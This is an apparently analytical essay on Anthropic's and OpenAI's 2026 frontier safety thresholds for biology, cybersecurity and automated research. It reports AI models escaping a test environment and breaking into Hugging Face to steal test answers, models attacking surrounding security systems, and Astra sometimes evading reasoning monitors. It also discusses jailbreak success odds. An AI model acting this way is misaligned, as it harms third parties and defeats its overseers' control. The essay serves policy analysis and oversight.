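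The details of the trial fit this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from someone experienced, but more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. They had far more trouble assembling DNA, which depends partly on choosing the right sequences and materials. Choosing these is knowledge work, and the models of mid-2025 were bad at it. Participants also struggled to produce a virus, but they could attempt this only after growing cells successfully, so the trial cannot cleanly separate the causes of failure.

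If wrong answers from the models were part of the bottleneck, better models could remove that part without anyone gaining hands-on skill. Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 1.00 out of 1 on the sequence design parts of Anthropic's two long virology tasks. These tasks differ from those in the trial, and the model did them without a novice involved. Still, the trial's result for novices may go out of date sooner than the theory about practical skill suggests.

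The need for practical skill is a much weaker barrier for a well-resourced team. People with recent doctorates can grow cells and assemble DNA, or hire someone who can. Anthropic believes such a team mainly lacks rare expert talent, so the important question is whether a model can supply expert judgment. The company concluded that Mythos Preview could not, because of its limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses to pursue.

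Some of the test results support that conclusion. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics provided a task that involves predicting how well biological sequences will work and then designing better ones. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field have attempted it. Opus 4.8 scored above their 90th percentile at prediction but below their 75th at design, where it also did worse than the older Opus 4.6. In another task, models did worse when they were given extra public data that they were free to ignore. Anthropic sees this as part of a general weakness at open-ended work.

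But this evidence has gaps. Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert misuse tests on Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Relying on an overall comparison is risky when models' capabilities are uneven. In Anthropic's general life science tests, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one task, equalled it on another and did worse on seven. It also did better on two of the automated weapons tests, although Anthropic judged that neither result meant a material increase in uplift.

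Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with human participants as well as automated tasks, and held its verdict on novel weapons "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and noted that the verdict depends heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. The most recent new automated test for novel weapons that MCNAIR knew of was the sequence design task in the Opus 4.8 card. Expert testing is probably the right way to assess judgment, but it is slow, and outsiders cannot rerun it as they could an automated test.

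Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise wrong answers from a model that novices often miss. If so, a trial with novices is weak evidence of what the same model could do for a specialist. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. They probably had more training than the novices the lower threshold describes. The higher threshold would cover help to people like them only if the model could stand in for an expert they lacked.

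## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds and the disputes of 2026

Cyberattacks ought to be the easiest of these dangers to test for, because a developer can give a model a real web browser in a closed laboratory and see whether the model can break into it. OpenAI did this in 2026, and that summer two of its models also broke into another company's systems without being asked to. People still disagreed about which thresholds the models had crossed, largely because of how OpenAI had worded the thresholds.

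### What the thresholds require

OpenAI defines each of its two cyber thresholds in one long sentence with an "or" in the middle. The table splits both sentences into parts. ("Hardened" systems have extra defences against attack.)

| Level | Words of the threshold | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Which bottlenecks, and for which attackers |
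| | "including by" | Whether the two routes that follow are the only ones or just examples |
| | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | How good the target's defences must be |
| | OR "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Which flaws are relevant, and how many a model must find |
| Critical | "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" | How often the model must succeed |
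| | "of all severity levels" | Whether minor flaws matter as well as severe ones |
| | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and which ones are critical |
| | "without human intervention" | Whether a person may choose the target or ask for another try |
| | OR "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | What makes a strategy new |
| | "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal" | How broad the goal must be |

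Each "or" makes a threshold easier to reach, because a model needs only one of the two routes, though it must meet every condition within that route. To reach Critical by the zero-day route, a model must find flaws and write working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many systems, without human help. If it misses even one of these conditions, it can reach Critical only by devising and carrying out new attack strategies.

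The condition "all severity levels" presumably means flaws up to and including the most severe. Taken literally, it would exclude a model that finds only the most dangerous flaws and misses minor ones, which OpenAI can hardly have intended. But even the looser reading excludes a model that finds hundreds of moderate flaws and no severe ones, although attackers can combine moderate flaws to do serious damage.

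The "many" condition depends on the number of systems a model can attack, regardless of how many people rely on each one. OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophes that its safeguards must prevent, and one is an exploit that spreads by itself through "a widely deployed system". A model that could attack only that one system could cause this catastrophe without meeting the "many" condition.

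The next table applies the wording to five invented models with uneven profiles.

| What the model can do | High? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and exploits severe flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, but is easily noticed inside a network | Yes | Yes, by the zero-day route |
| Runs whole attacks by itself, but only with published flaws and familiar methods | Yes, if the targets are reasonably hardened | No, because nothing about the attacks is new |
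| Finds severe flaws by itself, but only in one operating system that almost everyone uses | Yes | Not by the zero-day route, because one system is not many |
| Finds moderate flaws in almost everything, but never a severe one | Yes, if attackers can use the flaws | Not by the zero-day route |
| Makes expert attackers five times faster, but needs their direction throughout | Unclear | No |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that interprets the High threshold as requiring automation, raises concerns about models like the last one. But "including by" also allows a broader reading, in which automation is only one example of removing a bottleneck. If a gang can't run more attacks because its few experts have no spare time, a model that makes each expert five times faster removes much of that bottleneck.

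The Critical threshold for cyberattack is less flexible because both of its routes describe a model working without human direction. A model can't reach it by helping people, however much it helps. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, by contrast, has a route for a model that helps an expert. State hacking teams already have experts, so a model that removed the bottleneck in their work could be very dangerous and still be classified as High.

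### GPT-5.3-Codex and the question of autonomy

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to be rated High for cyberattack capability. At that level, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) if the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that safety experts claimed OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

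OpenAI sets out its thresholds in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. In the risk column, the phrase "in conjunction with" introduces the danger that a model could evade OpenAI's own controls, such as its monitoring, and leave the company unable to track other risks. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and sets no condition about autonomy.

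OpenAI's reading has some merit. The heading of the safeguards column describes them as "risk-specific", and the biology rows don't mention misalignment. The requirement in the cyber row therefore probably exists because of the risk to OpenAI's controls, which the policy links to autonomy. Under the policy, staff are also supposed to work out how a risk could arise in a particular deployment before they choose safeguards. A model that can't work alone for long is much less likely to get around the company's controls.

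Two other passages support the critics. Long-range autonomy is one of the policy's "research categories", abilities that OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. The listed response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High or Critical in a tracked category, so a High cyber rating is enough to require one, although these responses are labelled "potential" in the column heading.

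The second passage is in an appendix that lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is that the model can't act autonomously, which would be supported by the results of autonomy tests. To meet the requirement this way, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy. Saying that the model has not demonstrated autonomy isn't enough, just as failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't rule it out. The critics had the better reading, though OpenAI might have complied just by reporting convincing test results.

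Such results would have been hard to produce. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, through a long series of actions without human direction, including deceiving people "when needed". A model that is excellent at long technical work but very bad at deceiving an employee would have long-range autonomy for some attacks but not others. The policy doesn't specify how many kinds of attack a model must be able to carry out, or how reliably.

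OpenAI interprets the misalignment safeguards as depending on two abilities, cybersecurity and autonomy, and it seems to have been more cautious about cybersecurity. It later referred to "the first model we treated as High capability" in cybersecurity, which suggests that it applied the label as a precaution. For autonomy, it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability. When a safeguard depends on both abilities, a cautious developer has to assume that the model has both until it has ruled one out.

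### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model got out of an internal test environment and onto the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

Several critics told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said this followed from "a plain reading" of the threshold, because the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several zero-day exploits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical rating. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said if the incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

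Johnson also saw how OpenAI could deny that the threshold had been met. The definition mentions exploits "of all severity levels", and those in the breach may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

That defence applies only to the zero-day route, which also requires a model to be able to exploit flaws in many critical systems. One incident can't show that. The other route has neither condition. It requires a model to devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal. The models' goal was to do well on a test, and they chose Hugging Face as a target themselves.

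Whether their strategy was "novel" is debatable, but OpenAI's risk column gives new zero-days as an example of what makes a cyber operation novel. If that example applies, the main remaining question is whether the systems were "hardened", which the policy doesn't define. The critics' case is therefore stronger on this route than on the one where Johnson saw the loophole.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical. A spokesperson promised a technical report after a review, and OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a 26 August post about the incident. In a 7 August announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but did not explain why the breach fell short of Critical.

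The incident also revived the argument from February. Johnson pointed out that the models had clearly shown long-range autonomy and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

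A test run may not count as "large-scale internal deployment", so the policy might not have required monitoring here even on the critics' reading. More generally, a developer that bases its safeguards on its estimate of a model's abilities will have too few whenever that estimate is too low. Underestimates are more likely when a model's abilities are uneven, because weakness in one area can lead the developer not to expect strength in another.

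### Which condition Astra met

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the breach, had reached the Critical level. When the company confirmed the rating on 1 September, it repeated both ways a model can meet the threshold but did not specify which one applied to Astra.

OpenAI's summary points to the zero-day route. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools, discover unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording is easier to satisfy than the original because it replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", no longer requires the systems to be critical, and omits the phrase about severity.

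Astra's score of 100% on the ExploitBench test is the best-known evidence, but it is the least informative about this route. In the test, a model must build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model doesn't have to find new flaws, and it gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts fully succeeds. In its system card, OpenAI says the score may also be too high because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one that it remembered.

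Astra scored much lower on ExploitGym, at 42.4% according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitGym has 869 tasks and gives no credit for partial progress. Both benchmarks test the exploitation of known flaws, so a developer that relied on only one of them could have formed a very different impression of the model.

Newer tests provided more relevant evidence. OpenAI collected 20 severe V8 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. While working on these, Astra found two other unreported flaws and used them in its attack. In a test based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the 22 flaws were zero-days.

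OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 assistants at once. After 29 hours it had escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system in under 12 hours.

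These results largely resolve Johnson's doubt about severity, since Johnson's example was control of an operating system's core. It is less clear whether Astra worked "without human intervention". The experts contributed no ideas, but they noticed that the first version of the browser was too easy and asked for another attempt. On a sensible reading of the phrase, this doesn't matter, because any attacker could do the same.

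It is harder to tell whether Astra can attack "many hardened" systems. The security lab Irregular tested it on real software and hardware, on long attack scenarios and on short exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's system card give these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
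| Real systems, elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short exercises: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular had sorted the real systems by expected difficulty, but Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. A tester who stopped after Astra's poor results on the medium challenges would have underestimated it.

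In Irregular's tests, Astra found zero-days in a database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile phone, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which Astra broke out of in OpenAI's own test. The results may differ because OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened", or because OpenAI gave the model more time and computing power. If the threshold required fully hardened targets, Irregular's results alone would put Astra below it.

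Overall, the tests still support OpenAI's decision. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws, some very severe, in a browser, an operating system, a database and a phone. These kinds of product include some of the most widely used and best-defended software, although four may not count as "many".

The case for the other route is weaker. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of Irregular's 10 long scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%, so the result depends on whether "can" means succeeding once or succeeding reliably. The system card doesn't show that Astra, given a general goal, planned and carried out a new kind of attack on a well-defended organisation. Astra's ability to evade detection was mediocre and barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

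A crude calculation shows how much the choice of route matters. If an attack had three steps matching Irregular's three kinds of short exercise, multiplying the scores would give GPT-5.6 Sol a 41% chance of completing it and Astra 52%. Real attacks are not this simple, and Irregular tested the skills separately. On this measure, Astra was only slightly more dangerous than its predecessor, but on the real systems it solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34. The "or" in the threshold meant that Astra's weakness at evasion did not keep it below Critical. This was the right outcome because an experienced hacking team may already know how to stay hidden and lack mainly zero-days.

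Neither route depends on whether a model is inclined to attack without instructions, which was the problem in July. In a later test, OpenAI gave models very hard cyber tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. (The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.) In a correction to the system card, OpenAI warned that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable in other settings. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the lower rating, seems to have been more likely than Astra to attack without instructions.

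### "Halt further development"

Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never announced a complete halt. On 7 August it planned to "slow down development" of Astra until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's announcements give the following sequence. (Reinforcement learning is the late stage of training, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts.)

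| When | What OpenAI stopped or restricted | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls, after the two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many other Astra tasks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
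| 28 August | Some smaller experimental training runs | The large run, which restarted |
| 3 September | Advanced cyber functions, at first only for a small group of testers | Release to selected organisations, and within days to all paying ChatGPT users |

OpenAI can argue that it followed its policy throughout. The policy requires a halt for models at the Critical level, but only extra safeguards during development for models expected to reach it. OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical until 1 September, and by then it had specified its safeguards, so it no longer had a reason to stop. It had also delayed its largest training run until new safety and security requirements were in place, which is close to what the policy demands.

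If this argument is right, the halt never applied to the first model that crossed the threshold. Some development continued during the weeks when OpenAI thought the model might be Critical, and the formal rating came two days before the release. OpenAI may well have needed those weeks for testing, but a company that wanted to avoid a halt could use the same wording to delay the rating until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic's 2025 rule was to act as though a model had crossed a threshold until the company could show otherwise. That rule would have required the halt on 7 August.

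The policy also doesn't define the standard for ending a halt. Its appendix describes security controls and possible safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't do so. It therefore had to use the same few weeks to work out a Critical standard and decide whether Astra's safeguards met it.

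Those safeguards do make the released model much less useful to attackers than the model the experts tested. According to the system card, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to build a sample exploit for ordinary users, while Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders, completes 92%. OpenAI thus released a model rated Critical to the public but blocked most of the ability that earned it the rating.

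This protection works only if attackers can't find a way around it. In tests designed to trick it into giving cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The real risk is probably lower, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult requests for the tests, uses separate programs to detect misuse, and can ban persistent offenders.

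Safeguards against the model itself are harder to assess. One of the main ones for Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, is monitoring its written reasoning, which works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI hasn't seen signs that Astra hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and Astra behaved better than Sol in most of the other alignment tests.

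Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI expected the restrictions to also block some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses fixing their own software. OpenAI has since widened access for approved users. In November it used its Daybreak programme to introduce a specialised model for finding and fixing flaws, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

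### The unpublished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a new Preparedness Framework, which it said would bring its safeguards for training and deployment together and "better reflect the capabilities of future models". It did not mention any particular change to the thresholds. OpenAI had not published the framework by early December, so the wording of its future cyber thresholds is unknown.

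OpenAI continues to use the old levels. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still has a section on tests for "Critical cybersecurity capabilities". The old wording also affects how OpenAI complies with the law. In its separate document for Californian and European requirements, published in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

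The framework has no level above Critical, so a later model can become far better at cyberattack without crossing another threshold. This shortcoming has become more pressing since Astra's release. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model OpenAI rated in September, passed the hardest cybersecurity test of the UK's AI Security Institute in five hours. The institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", but the result can't raise the model's rating under the current framework.

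OpenAI can still respond to growing risks without a new threshold. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the company pulled the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1, in late September after security worries. But above the Critical level, the framework no longer commits OpenAI in advance to stronger safeguards as its models' cyber abilities grow. The company has to decide case by case whether its existing safeguards are still enough.

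## Cybersecurity in Anthropic's policy: a strong ability outside the threshold table

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The table in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four rows: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The row on misaligned systems comes closest to covering cyberattacks, since hacking skills would help a model sabotage its developer's work. But that row covers what a model might do by itself, not how criminals or spies might use it.

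### How cyber left the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a separate list for abilities that might need stricter safeguards but for which Anthropic did not yet know where to set a threshold. The only entry was cyber operations, defined as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic planned to consult experts, test its models and consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments". It aimed to work out a threshold for a later version, though it thought stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because the same abilities also help defenders.

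The next version, 3.0, had neither the cyber entry nor a cyber threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not explain the removal, and suggests the company may have come to see cyberattacks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The changelog lists four revisions since, up to version 3.4 in July 2026, and none of them restored the entry or added a cyber threshold.

GovAI's explanation fits the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". But Anthropic uses a lower bar in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. That framework counts more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage as catastrophic. It covers cyber offence among other threats, and Anthropic rates models on each threat in tiers. In June 2026, Anthropic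 (2026) also proposed legal duties for developers that focus on four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic therefore treats cyberattack as a catastrophic risk when it writes for regulators and lawmakers, but not in its voluntary policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company has a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member, but only its compliance framework now does so.

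### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model turned out to be far better at cyberattacks than any previous Claude model. The omission of the cyber entry therefore came to matter quickly, though Anthropic may not have known about the model's ability when it dropped the entry.

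Anthropic's older tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. It solved each of the 35 hacking-competition puzzles that Anthropic used from the Cybench benchmark in all ten attempts. In CyberGym, a model receives a rough description of a known flaw in open-source software and must reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The difference was larger when the models had to build attacks. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a test that gave models 50 groups of crashes to start from and left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. Mythos Preview very reliably picked the most exploitable flaws, and nearly all its successes used the same two. It still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those two.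 It could use four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

Mythos Preview's cyber abilities were uneven. In outside tests, it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed at a simulation of operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery, and could not find a new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. If Anthropic had set a threshold for attacks on power grids or water systems, these failures might have put the model below it, even though the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

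Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, "largely due to" its cyber abilities. It offered the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A footnote in the system card adds that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company's verdicts on the individual threats explain why:

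| Threat | In the policy's table? | Anthropic's verdict on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Hard to tell whether it crosses the threshold; risk very low with safeguards |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Below the threshold; risk low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misaligned systems | Yes | Threat applies; risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
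| Automated research | Yes | Below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| Cyberattack | No | A "step-change" in finding and exploiting flaws |

The largest change in Mythos Preview's abilities was in cybersecurity, which has no row in the policy's threshold table. Anthropic judged that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. If it had followed only the table, it could have released the model with filters for biology and chemistry but none for hacking.

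### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic now offers its strongest model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

This approach suits an uneven model because it restricts the dangerous abilities and leaves the others available. In April, Anthropic planned for its future public models to block requests with almost no innocent purpose, such as those for computer worms, as well as most requests for exploits, which defenders sometimes need. The filters have since become broader. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on its public models that "block most cyber work", along with three tiers of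 access for security professionals who qualify. Version 2.2 only promised to consider tiered access, and Anthropic deleted that passage before adopting the practice.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who gets past Fable's filters has much of what Anthropic reserves for approved users. In the system card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Someone who stole the weights would not need to break the safeguards.

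Anthropic's promised protection against such theft comes from the biology rows. The company left sophisticated insiders out of its security standard because it expected the danger from biological weapons to come from large numbers of users. That reasoning doesn't apply to cyberattacks, where a single state hacking team with a stolen model could do a great deal of damage.

The table also influences which safeguards get the most thorough testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a public goal to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic achieved this in October, almost three months early, but the goal covered only the filters for chemical and biological weapons. The company also tests its cyber filters but has not set the same public goal for them.

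### Abilities that nobody listed

Anthropic had foreseen the danger of cyberattacks but later removed the entry on them from its policy. In July 2026, Mythos Preview showed an ability that the old entry had not described. Working with one researcher, it found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers. (A digital signature proves, for example, that a software update comes from its maker.) Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

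The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits makes an attack far easier. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no damage and probably prevented future damage. But a model that can break a proposed scheme might also break one that banks or software companies already use.

Version 2.2 gave three examples of dangerous cyber operations: new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware, and network intrusions that are hard to detect. Finding a mathematical weakness in a signature scheme is not much like any of them. OpenAI's Critical threshold wouldn't have covered it either, because it concerns attacks on systems in use. A developer with a cyber threshold can therefore still miss a sudden advance within cybersecurity.

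A list of thresholds is in effect a forecast of which abilities will become dangerous first. Mistakes in the forecast would matter less if abilities rose together, because a model with a dangerous unlisted ability would usually cross one of the listed thresholds at about the same time. But abilities don't always rise together. Mythos Preview's cyber abilities leapt ahead while Anthropic still judged the model to be below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research.

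Anthropic's threshold for automated research offers some protection against dangers its table does not list. The company warns that AI able to speed up AI research could quickly bring about all the other threats in the table "(and more)". Once a model can automate or dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm of any kind, which would include a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. The recommendation does not apply before that point, so it offers no protection against a dangerous ability that arrives earlier, as strong cybersecurity ability did.

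### Judgement or commitment

One position is that a frontier safety policy should cover only the few gravest risks and leave the rest to the company's judgement. Anthropic leans toward this view, writing that it wants to keep the policy "focused on our most central measures" for the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Each new threshold would need its own tests and safeguards, which would take staff away from work on dangers that could kill far more people.

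Fixed safeguards are also harder to apply to cyberattacks than to biological weapons, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A rule that barred everyone from using Mythos Preview's cyber abilities would have excluded the organisations in Project Glasswing. Having no cyber threshold may even have made Anthropic more candid. According to GovAI, Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because crossing a threshold could bring such burdensome obligations that the company had an incentive not to declare one crossed. Without a cyber threshold, it could describe Mythos Preview's abilities in full without triggering any obligation under the policy.

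The restrictions may have helped, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and the attackers used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in all but one, an illicit attempt to train another model on Claude's answers. However, Mythos had few users during this period, and the company can report only the misuse it detects. Defenders have also benefited less than Anthropic hoped. When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider programme to help them in October, it acknowledged that Project Glasswing had found many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

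The opposing position is that a company can drop restraint outside its policy whenever it becomes inconvenient, because that restraint is not a commitment. To change the policy, Anthropic must get its board's approval, consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publish the new text with a record of the changes. The policy requires none of these steps before Anthropic loosens its cyber filters or gives more people access to Mythos, and it sets no standard that the filters must meet.

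The omission also weakens another promise. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that finds a much better way to reduce "our prioritized risks" at a similar cost. The policy doesn't define that phrase, but it presumably means the risks in the table. If so, the promise doesn't cover better cyber safeguards at OpenAI or Google.

Defenders of judgement can reply that written commitments aren't permanent either. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and Anthropic did delete the cyber entry without giving a reason. But the deletion was public, so GovAI was able to notice it. Anthropic made a similar argument in publishing its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It wrote that the law ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly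 later" as models improve or competition grows.

The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic made a good decision in April, but it shows only what the company chose when its new model was clearly ahead of its earlier ones and it had a programme ready for defenders. A commitment matters most when caution would put the company at a disadvantage, for instance when a competitor has just released a similar model to everyone.

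Anthropic could strengthen its cyber restrictions without adding a threshold by covering cyber in its Risk Reports. The policy lists the threats each report must cover, and Anthropic may add others. Once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep to that description or track and report any noteworthy change, so including cyber would make the restrictions harder to drop unnoticed. However, the August 2026 report did not include cyber among its core threats. Mowshowitz called this "odd, even now", accepting that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own but arguing that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

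Anthropic has continued to hold back in ways that its policy doesn't require. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. In August it wrote that it did "not currently have plans" to release a stronger internal model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its next model to give researchers time to develop new protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

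## The thresholds for automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, almost three weeks before it announced that delay, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. It did so in an amended filing while preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

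The two statements are compatible because there are two ways to meet the threshold. One depends on what a model can do, and the other on how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

### Replacing researchers or speeding up research

OpenAI and Google also use both replacement tests, which check whether a model could do the researchers' jobs, and results tests, which measure how much faster the work goes.

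| Threshold | Condition | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | Models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Replacement (weakest link) |
| Anthropic, second route | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Results |
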